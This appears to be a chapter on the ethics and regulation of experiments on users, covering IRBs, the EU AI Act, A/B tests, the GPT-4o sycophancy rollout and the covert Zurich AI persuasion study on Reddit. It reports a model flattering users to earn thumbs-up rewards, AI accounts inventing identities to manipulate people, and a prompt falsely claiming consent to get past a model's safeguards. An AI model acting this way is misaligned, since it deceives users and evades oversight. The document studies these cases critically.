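If a university had to answer the remaining questions about the same plan, the test would probably not be exempt, because nobody agreed to it and a month of induced affection is too long to count as brief. A review board would have to decide whether the risk of dependence was minimal, which is what the company is running the test to find out. The board might well require consent, or a smaller test first.

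The company could also hire a professor to help with the design while keeping all the data, which is roughly what happened in the Cornell case. A cautious professor would ask the university's board in writing, before the test begins, whether this role counts as taking part in the research, because the board can't change the test once the paper is ready.

The professor would also have to get the paper published. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), which published the emotional contagion study, requires authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 the journal warned readers about the paper by attaching an expression of concern, which is less severe than a retraction. Verma had doubts about consent and opting out, but he noted that the rule did not stop the authors from using data Facebook had collected, and that the editors had judged the paper fit to publish based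 on the information they had. The experiment had taken place two and a half years earlier, and a journal can do very little for subjects once a study is over.

### Should the rule cover companies?

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that at least one state already applied the rule to companies. Maryland passed a law in 2002 that requires anyone doing research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, even if the regulations themselves don't cover that research. In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), Grimmelmann concluded that Facebook had broken this law, because it had users in Maryland and had obtained neither a board's approval nor valid consent. He thought the dating site OkCupid had also broken it by telling some badly matched couples that they were an excellent match. He and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry asked the state's attorney general to intervene.

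No court appears to have ruled on the argument. The wording of the law firmly supports it, but a company could reply that its tests are product development, not research, or that Maryland can't regulate a website run from California. If Grimmelmann is right, the law would cover the company with the affectionate chatbot. At least for users in Maryland, the company would have to qualify for an exemption, obtain consent or persuade a board to waive that requirement. A company that can't reliably tell where its users live would have to do so for everyone.

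Grimmelmann also objected to what he called IRB laundering, in which academics avoid review by their own board by letting a company run the experiment. This is a serious worry whatever one thinks of Maryland's law, because the loophole gives researchers a reason to do their riskiest work where there is the least oversight.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, disagreed that Facebook had done anything unlawful or plainly unethical. In a 2014 post, *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, she argued that a review board could have found the conditions for waiving consent satisfied. She reasoned that the added risk was small because Facebook's algorithm was already filtering users' feeds, and that asking for consent would have biased the results. Later that summer she and five co-authors made a similar case in Nature, supported by more than two dozen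 other ethicists. They warned that condemning the study would push companies to experiment in secret. In her broader defence of A/B tests, Meyer also argues that companies that don't experiment change the product for everybody without knowing whether the change works.

Meyer's argument about the waiver is persuasive, but it shows only that a board might have granted one, and no board considered the question. A board could have asked Facebook to exclude minors, to hide fewer posts from each person, or to send the notice that the rule calls for whenever appropriate. These changes would have been easy to make and would have addressed much of the public complaint. So one can accept Meyer's view of the risk and still agree with Grimmelmann that somebody outside the company should have judged it.

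Extending the federal definition of research to companies would place the heaviest burden on those that share what they learn. A company that studies loneliness in order to publish would need a review board, while one that runs the same test only to sell more subscriptions could say that it wasn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in 2019, was meant to avoid this by regulating experiments on users directly. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million monthly users. These services would have needed each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. They would also have needed an independent review board and would have had to disclose, at least every 90 days, any experiments meant to increase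 engagement or sales. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced these rules.

The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it did not become law either time. Its consent requirement was in one respect stricter than the Common Rule's, because it had no waiver for harmless studies. A platform would have needed every participant's consent to test a voting reminder like the one San Diego's board approved. But the bill's size threshold would have excluded most companion chatbots, including small ones whose users are unusually attached to them.

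### The European rules

The European Union directly regulates AI systems offered on its market, wherever the provider is based, so a study's source of funding matters much less there than in the United States. The parts of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, that apply to a system depend on what it does and what it is for.

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A chatbot that secretly argued for a basic income might count as deceptive, but a shift of 0.034 SD in opinion is hard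 to describe as significant harm. A chatbot that used a lonely user's affection to persuade her to give up her savings would much more clearly fall under the ban.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. A test in which a chatbot passes for a human customer-service agent would break this rule. A test like that of Velez and colleagues would not, since participants knew they were using a chatbot, though not which view it was meant to promote.

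Articles 60 and 61 come closest to a European Common Rule for AI. They cover tests of certain high-risk systems on real people before the system goes on the market. Among these are systems intended to influence an election or the way people vote. The provider has to:

- submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval;
- register the test;
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more;
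- make sure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions;
- let people leave at any time and have their personal data deleted.

Under Article 61, people must give informed consent after being told about the nature and objectives of the test, its duration and their right to withdraw. The only exception is for some law-enforcement testing. Unlike the American rule, Article 61 does not let a board waive consent because a covert test is harmless or because asking for consent would spoil the result. A provider therefore could not use these articles to test a vote-winning chatbot on Europeans without their knowledge.

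Most chatbots, however, are not on the high-risk list. A companion app or a general-purpose assistant does not become high-risk just because people sometimes talk to it about politics. The articles also concern testing before release, whereas companies run most A/B tests on products that people already use. The affectionate-tone test could therefore go ahead in Europe without approval under Article 60, as long as users knew they were talking to an AI and the tone did not amount to harmful manipulation. The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could cover a chatbot that a university built for one experiment.

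Articles 60 and 61 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same date as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as elections, but not this disclosure duty. Anyone planning a test of a high-risk system should check the amended Act for the final dates.

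Data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using the personal data of people in the EU and must tell them why it is using it. Political opinions and health details have extra protection, so a company that records how its chatbot changes users' politics or mental health will usually need their explicit consent or a specific legal exemption for research. It may also have to assess the risks in writing before it starts. Because these duties apply to the use of personal data rather than to persuasion itself, a company that changed its chatbot's tone for everybody without recording how people reacted would have fewer of them, even though it would influence just as many people and learn nothing about the harm.

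## Testing a chatbot's manner as a product change

A company that wants a warmer chatbot can give the new tone to everyone at once or try it in an A/B test first. Critics say such tests experiment on the public. Defenders reply that changing the tone for everyone at once is also an experiment, but nobody learns anything from it. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, found that they liked it, and released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

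### How a company runs an A/B test

The company's software usually turns each account number into a random-looking number and uses that to pick a version, so a person gets the same version on every visit. Before starting, the company picks a main metric, such as the share of users who come back the following week. It also picks guardrail metrics, commonly crashes, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves. If the new version does well, the company releases it in stages, perhaps to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, and watches the same metrics at each stage. It keeps the old version ready so it can switch people back, which engineers call a rollback.

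A guardrail that flags only statistically significant harm can miss a large one. Suppose a company gives a warmer tone to 50,000 users and keeps the old tone for another 50,000. The share who return the next week rises from 60% to 61%, an increase of about three standard errors, so the new tone clearly works by that measure. The share who spend more than four hours a day with the chatbot rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from −0.03 to +0.23 percentage points. The new tone would pass the guardrail, but the data are compatible with heavy use rising by more than a fifth, which would mean about 230,000 more heavy users in a product with 100 million users.

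A safer rule is to pass a guardrail only if the top of the interval stays below a limit the company set before the test, such as 0.1 points. The warmer tone would fail that rule, and the company would have to run a larger test or drop the change.

Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2017 that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 of these tests a year, many of them on millions of users. Only about a third of the changes Microsoft tested were improvements, which is a strong practical argument for testing. Small changes of wording can matter outside technology companies too. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (2020) describes how NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, completed ten randomized tests within a year at an annual cost of $350,000. In one, changing a few sentences in a telephone script made calls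 shorter and got more patients to make appointments.

Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou (2022) point out in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* that platforms don't ask the people in their A/B tests for consent, and that those people rarely know about the tests. Instead, the terms of service include a line about research or product improvement. In a 2023 Pew survey, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading a privacy policy.

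### OkCupid's false scores

In July 2014, a month after the outcry over Facebook's emotional contagion study, the dating site OkCupid announced that it experimented on its users too. The site showed each pair of users a percentage that estimated how well they would get on. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, co-founder Rudder (2014) explained that the company wondered whether the number worked only because people believed it. To test this, the site told some pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%, and told some good matches they were bad ones.

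Badly matched people who saw a high score sent each other more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which the site counted as a real conversation. Rudder concluded that the suggestion of compatibility worked about as well as actual compatibility. A reader called Jennifer objected in the comments that four messages show only that people trusted the site enough to give each other a chance. She said she had stayed on two-hour dates with people who bored her because she trusted the site's match ratings of over 90%.

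Rudder defended the test in a radio interview, Zwillich and Rudder's *It's Not OK Cupid* (2014). He argued that if the algorithm was no good, the site was misleading all four million of its users, and finding out required misleading a few. He agreed that the test served the company, not the public. He also said that everyone who sent a message under a false score later received the correct score. If only those people were notified, the notices missed the well-matched pairs who saw a 30% score and never wrote to each other, and these pairs had the most to lose.

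OkCupid could have answered the question Rudder said worried him most without lying to users. It could have hidden the score from some of them and checked whether high-scoring pairs still got on better than low-scoring ones. That would have tested the algorithm, though not the power of suggestion.

### LinkedIn's job contacts

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn varied how often its "People You May Know" feature suggested close contacts and distant ones. The tests covered about 20 million people. LinkedIn told them nothing false, but UPI (2022) reported that it did not notify them of the tests. After the first wave, researchers at LinkedIn and MIT realized that the results could settle the old sociological question of whether acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work.

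They found that moderately distant contacts were the most useful for finding a job. According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2022, people who got more suggestions of such contacts were twice as likely to land a job at a new contact's company as people who got more suggestions of close contacts. The chance that any single new contact led to a job was well under 1% in either case, so the typical user lost little, but across 20 million people the difference probably kept somebody from getting a job.

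Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author of the study, said that no one was put at a disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, but it is a reasonable defence if he meant that nobody could have known beforehand which suggestions would work better. Another co-author, Sinan Aral of MIT, said the aim was to learn which algorithm was better and then give it to everyone. But when the results came out, LinkedIn had not changed "People You May Know" because of them. It had used them in other features, including one that tells members when a contact is hiring.

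LinkedIn said it had acted within its user agreement and had done the research "without any experimentation on members", although the published study referred to millions of "experimental subjects". The company's rules barred outside researchers from experimenting on members, but, as the NZ Herald article notes, no policy plainly told members that LinkedIn itself might do so. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, in The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, counted 46 pages of legal text that a member would have to read to find out. Klugman also complained that LinkedIn had not told people afterwards, which would have taken little effort.

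### The A/B illusion

Few people would have complained if LinkedIn had changed its suggestions for everybody. Michelle Meyer, who defended the emotional contagion study, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to a comparison of two policies even though they would accept either one if a company imposed it on everyone. Users in such a test get nothing worse than what the company could have given everyone without complaint, and they have not consented in either case.

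In one of her examples, the education publisher Pearson added encouraging messages to its software for some students but not others. News of the test drew public criticism. Students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems, so adding them for everyone on instinct would have made the product worse.

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he prints it on the doctors' badges, some that he hangs it on posters, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

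The researchers found the same pattern for genetic testing, self-driving cars and retirement plans, among other subjects, but not for basic income. Doctors and nurses disliked the experiments about as much as the public did. When participants explained their ratings, 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

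Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In their six studies of corporate experiments, people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception or unequal outcomes. If they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment too, but somewhat less than the policy. In the Esade interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn says employees don't mind if their company tests a €5 reward for going to the gym, but do mind if it tests a fine for not going, because they hate the fine.

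The same three researchers argued that the effect Meyer's team had found was arithmetical. In *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019), they give the example of a dessert with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that assigns each person one or the other, even if none of them dislikes experiments. A fair test therefore compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

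Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so the critics had to estimate each person's rating of their less-liked policy by pairing up answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the re-analysis showed no aversion to experiments. They also thought the hospital scenario was flawed because only in the experimental version does the director know of two ways to prevent deadly infections and withhold one from each patient.

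In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues then ran the comparison the critics had asked for by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment.

| Scenario | Each person's less-liked policy (average, 1 to 5) | The experiment (average, 1 to 5) | People who objected only to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
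| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less, so the dessert problem can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of all participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was split, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

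Later work has not settled the argument. Mažar and two colleagues (2023) reported in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* that the aversion mostly disappeared when they changed the scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) noted in their reply, *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, that the one exact repetition had reproduced the aversion. The other six versions changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which changes mattered.

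*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public about medical and public health experiments. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment lower than the option they liked less. The aversion was weakest for trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, when it was clear that experts did not yet know the answer.

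A substantial minority therefore dislikes some experiments as such, but its size depends heavily on the subject and how the experiment is described. A test of two greetings probably resembles the low-stakes corporate cases that people accepted, while a test of how a chatbot answers grieving users looks more like the hospital case. A company that announces a test should say plainly that it does not know which version is better. Simonsohn advises telling users about tests and, when in doubt, surveying people beforehand on whether each version would be acceptable on its own.

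### Where the argument fails

Meyer's argument requires that both versions be acceptable for everyone and that neither be clearly better. OkCupid's test fails this condition, because no user would accept a dating site that gave everybody false scores. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to this lie, not to the experiment. The emotional contagion study is harder to judge. Facebook already filtered everyone's feed, but it had no plan to hide cheerful posts from all its users and would have struggled to defend one.

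A company can apply the condition by asking whether it would release each version to everybody and announce it. A chatbot that guilt-trips people who try to end a conversation would fail the condition, however short the test, and so would a cold version that the company built only to see how lonely users cope.

An average can also hide harm to some users here. Most users might find an affectionate tone acceptable while people with few other relationships come to depend on it. The company therefore has to consider how the test could affect the people most likely to be harmed, and may have to leave them out of it.

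Another problem with the argument is that a change made for everyone, though it affects more people, is much easier to notice than a hidden test. When a product changes for everyone, users compare experiences, journalists write about the change and competitors advertise the alternative. Someone in a hidden test can't tell whether the chatbot has changed or she has just had an unusual conversation.

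### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

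OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

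The new version then went through the company's usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions without any users, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance, but it was not yet part of the release process.
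- In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the model, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were less happy. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times, citing employees, that users in the A/B test had preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. They also reported that the internal warnings were more specific than OpenAI had suggested. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate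 the user.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a good score on them was not independent evidence of quality. If flattery brings people back, the fault itself also raises the return rate. Willison, a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model. That is fair, but without a measure of sycophancy, those people had only their impressions to weigh against the test results.

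Rare harms would have been even harder to detect. Suppose the new version raised the number of users who had a mental health crisis from two in 10,000 to three. By the sample-size formula for the voting experiments, OpenAI would have needed more than 300,000 people in each group to detect this increase, and a way to count crises. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 50,000 more people in crisis.

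Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The release had also been quick, which was part of the problem. If OpenAI had paused the release at 5% of users for a week, it would still have had 25 million people to hear from, and the other 475 million would have kept the old model.

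### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and improve its A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice.

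The company also promised an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would sometimes try a model before its release. These volunteers would consent to the test, but most will be enthusiasts, so the company can't learn from them how a new tone affects lonely or unwell people who would never sign up to test software. Neither account mentions telling the people in ordinary A/B tests that they are in one.

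OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, from August 2025, gave early results on sycophancy from a random sample of real replies. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025 the company said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. The April test lacked these checks. The commercial pressure remains, however. The New York Times reported that in October the head of ChatGPT set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

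### Who reviews a company's tests

The law seldom requires an outside board to review a product test, so most review happens inside the company. In October 2014, after the outcry over its emotional contagion study, Facebook announced extra review for research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, along with training for new engineers.

Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who worked at Facebook, described the company's process for reviewing research in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. A manager who knows the research area reads each proposal first and can approve it if it is routine or send it to a committee that includes specialists in law, policy and ethics. Reviewers consider the research's potential value to society and to Facebook, what harm it might do, whether it fits what users expect and how it protects their data.

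The question about users' expectations is a good one, and asking it would probably have stopped OkCupid from showing false scores. But Facebook's reviewers worked for the company whose product they were judging, whereas a university board must have a member with no other tie to the institution. The manager's role is another weak point, because the committee sees a difficult study only if the manager recognizes it as difficult, and a test of a "friendlier" chatbot could easily look routine.

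MIT's review board approved the LinkedIn study, but the researchers had the idea for it only after the first wave of tests, so the board could not have changed what happened to the four million people in that wave.

Under its published process, OpenAI mainly reviews the model. Safety checks before the A/B test protect the people in it from some dangers, but the company's account describes no step for deciding whether those people should be told about the test or whether some of them should be excluded. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. The council advises OpenAI, which remains responsible for the decisions.

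A company can also study its riskier questions outside the product. Google DeepMind did this when it tested chatbots with memory on recruited participants instead of unsuspecting customers. For a change like a more affectionate tone, a developer could start with such a trial and move to an A/B test only if the trial found no sign of harm. The A/B test would then need a wellbeing guardrail, a limit set in advance, and a named person outside the product team who can stop it.

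## Testing without telling participants: the Reddit persuasion experiment

Researchers who don't own a platform can't run an A/B test on one. To study how AI persuades people in ordinary life, they can recruit volunteers or join existing online debates. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team that had planned its study at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, without telling the members or Reddit.

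A member of this forum posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Anyone who replies directly to the post has to challenge some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, even partly, the poster awards the person who wrote it a "delta", the mathematical symbol for change. This is convenient for researchers because people say in public, without being paid, that someone has changed their mind. But the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments.

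### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Their system handled each new post in four steps:

1. An AI model discarded the post if a good answer would need knowledge of anything after 2023.
2. The system randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions: generic, personalized or community-style.
3. AI models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
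4. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received a profile of the person who wrote it. The profile contained a separate model's guesses about the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The community-style replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that won deltas.

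The team started with 34 accounts. Ho's (2025) *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other members could no longer see their comments. The other 13 stayed active. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

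Many of the AI-written comments relied on invented identities and experiences. Accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to label 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. In 42.9% of these, the supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a traumatic past, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience.

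### The reported success rates

When the researchers wrote their abstract, the experiment was still running and the accounts had commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
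| AI, community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The first three rows are the most trustworthy part of the study because chance decided which kind of AI reply each post received. They show no detectable benefit from profiling people. Personalized and generic replies differed by 1.2 points, and if the three groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. By the sample-size formula for the voting experiments, the researchers would have needed about 15,000 posts in each group to detect a gap that small, which would have taken more than 30 years at 478 usable posts every four months. The most intrusive part of the experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing whether profiling works, unless its effect was very large.

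Training a model on successful human comments seems to have made it less persuasive than the generic version, though the difference is barely statistically significant.

### Were the humans a fair comparison?

The researchers concluded that their AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That claim depends on the last row of the table, which doesn't come from randomized assignment. Human members chose which posts to answer, when to answer them and how much effort to make. A one-line reply at the bottom of a long thread counts the same as a careful essay. Each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates before it was posted, and half of the comments in the released archive were longer than 226 words.

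The researchers' way of counting favored the humans in one respect, because it included only direct replies to the post and credited each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion below it. Such choices can greatly affect the measured success rate. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which counted comments of every kind in older political and social discussions on the same forum, found that only 0.8% won a delta (7,254 of 864,890).

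The researchers report that the result held after they adjusted for how soon after the post each comment appeared, so the AI's speed does not seem to account for it. The AI's personalized replies also had a higher success rate than 99% of individual members who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, and than 98% of an expert group who had already earned at least 30 deltas. These comparisons are better evidence than the overall average because they leave out people who rarely take part. But the experts still chose which posts to answer, and the AI could invent a different identity for each thread, such as a veteran or a surrogate mother, which an honest member could not do.

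The invented identities make the results much harder to interpret. If an account won a delta by describing an assault that never happened, the poster may have been responding to the false testimony rather than the argument, and nobody can now separate the two. The Decoder suggests that the personas were part of the personalized condition, but the researchers describe that condition as adding only facts about the poster. Jaidka and Ahmed could not check because the released comments aren't labeled by condition or model. The experiment therefore compared AI models that were free to invent biographies with people who were presumably mostly truthful about themselves. The researchers could have concluded much more about AI if they had randomly assigned some posts to skilled human writers and barred both sides from inventing a biography.

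### Deleted posts

The researchers excluded 55% of the posts they had commented on. People who lose interest in a discussion are probably more likely to delete it and less likely to award deltas, so excluding these posts could have raised the success rate.

By a rough calculation, the rates in the table imply about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts, or 14.6% across the three conditions. In the worst case, where none of the 583 deleted posts produced a delta, the rate on all 1,061 would be 6.6%. The researchers don't say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human baseline. The AI's overall rate was more than five times the human one if they did, but could have been as little as two and a half times if they didn't. The raw totals in The Decoder give 7.7 deltas per 100 comments, close to the worst-case rate, though they cover a longer period and may count some things differently.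 The AI did better than the average human comment either way, but the data don't support a range as precise as "three to six times".

The exclusion could also distort the comparison between the AI conditions. Someone unsettled by a reply that seems tailored to their age and politics might delete the post, and the results would then omit that reaction. As in Facebook's 2012 voting experiment, it is safer to report the result for everyone assigned to each condition alongside the result for the smaller group.

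### What a delta measures

A delta records a change of view that the poster acknowledges at the time. The poster may have abandoned the original view, accepted one exception to it, or wanted to be gracious to someone who took the trouble to reply. The researchers did not contact posters later to see whether the change lasted. In the survey experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, well under half of a chatbot's effect remained after a month, and there is no reason to expect the changes behind deltas to last longer.

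The people who award deltas have also asked for counterarguments, so the AI accounts didn't have to wait for their subject to come up, as the covert chatbot did in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The Zurich results may be a fair guide to what an AI account can do in a debating forum, but not to what it could do in a group for dog owners or with people who don't want to be argued with.

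### Bots persuading bots

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, raise the possibility that some of the posters were AI models, so that the experiment partly measured whether AI can persuade AI. The experimenters had no way to verify that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to people. Human commenters may also have used AI to sharpen their arguments. AI posters might be too easily impressed by AI prose, which could inflate the AI's measured advantage, while AI help for the human commenters would raise the baseline and shrink the gap. Nobody knows how common either problem was.

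The researchers took the episode as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities, because no member raised the suspicion that an AI had written the accounts' comments. That is fair as a point about the members, but Reddit banned 21 of the team's 34 accounts within their first two weeks, and an operator using the same methods would have lost them too. The abstract doesn't mention the bans, although they are probably among the more useful things the experiment revealed about Reddit's defences.

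### The ethics committee's advice

The project went to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization, and the only one that involved bots. According to the university's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

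The researchers did not comply with the rules and told participants nothing until the experiment was over. They could do this because the committee's opinions are recommendations with no legal force. They nevertheless told the forum's moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and their abstract makes the same claim. The committee could not have blocked the study, although readers who see "approved by an ethics committee" in a paper will usually assume that it had that power.

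The researchers also changed their plan after the review. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had considered arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had submitted a group application, which the university accepts even when the details of each study are still open. This process suits four similar surveys, but here it let the riskiest study in the group proceed under a description that no longer matched it.

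In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams interpret this as a way to get around the model's safety restrictions. Whatever the intention, someone on the team recognized that consent mattered and claimed to have it when they did not.

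### Was secrecy necessary?

The researchers' main defence was that "an unaware setting was necessary". They argued that earlier studies had relied on paid volunteers in artificial conditions, and that people who have agreed to a persuasion test can't react as they would to a real manipulator, who gives no warning. They added that their accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000.

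This explains why the researchers hid the fact that an AI was writing. It doesn't explain the profiles or the invented traumas, since the generic condition needed no profiles and did about as well. The researchers could say that a realistic test had to include both because a real propagandist would also profile people and invent identities, but they can't easily combine that defence with what they had told the moderators, which was that they were studying persuasion in "an ethical scenario", where people ask for arguments against their own views.

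In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets conditions for research without consent that are close to the US conditions for waiving it. She also requires that the knowledge gained justify the study and that people can withdraw their data afterwards. Hurst thinks the study probably stopped being low-risk when the AI posed as a trauma therapist, but admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen this. A researcher on the team did see those comments, though, while reviewing the AI's comments for harmful content, and let them through.

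That review was the main safeguard, and it looks weak in other ways. The researchers maintained that none of their comments argued for harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Someone reviewing more than a thousand comments without written criteria for rejection will miss some harmful ones, or accept them because they are only arguments.

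### The objections

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated. He had given up most other social media and joined the forum because it was "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". The moderators objected to anyone manipulating members without asking, but not to research in general. One of them told Retraction Watch that they were glad to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in.

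The moderators also disputed that the study had found anything new. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney made a milder version of this point, saying that the finding agreed with earlier laboratory experiments. The title quotes Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades. Casey Fiesler, who also specializes in the ethics of such research, told the magazine that Facebook's emotional contagion study had upset the public, but that this "felt a lot more personal". The comparison seems right, because Facebook hid posts that real friends had written, while the Zurich experiment involved studying a stranger's history and then lying to that person directly.

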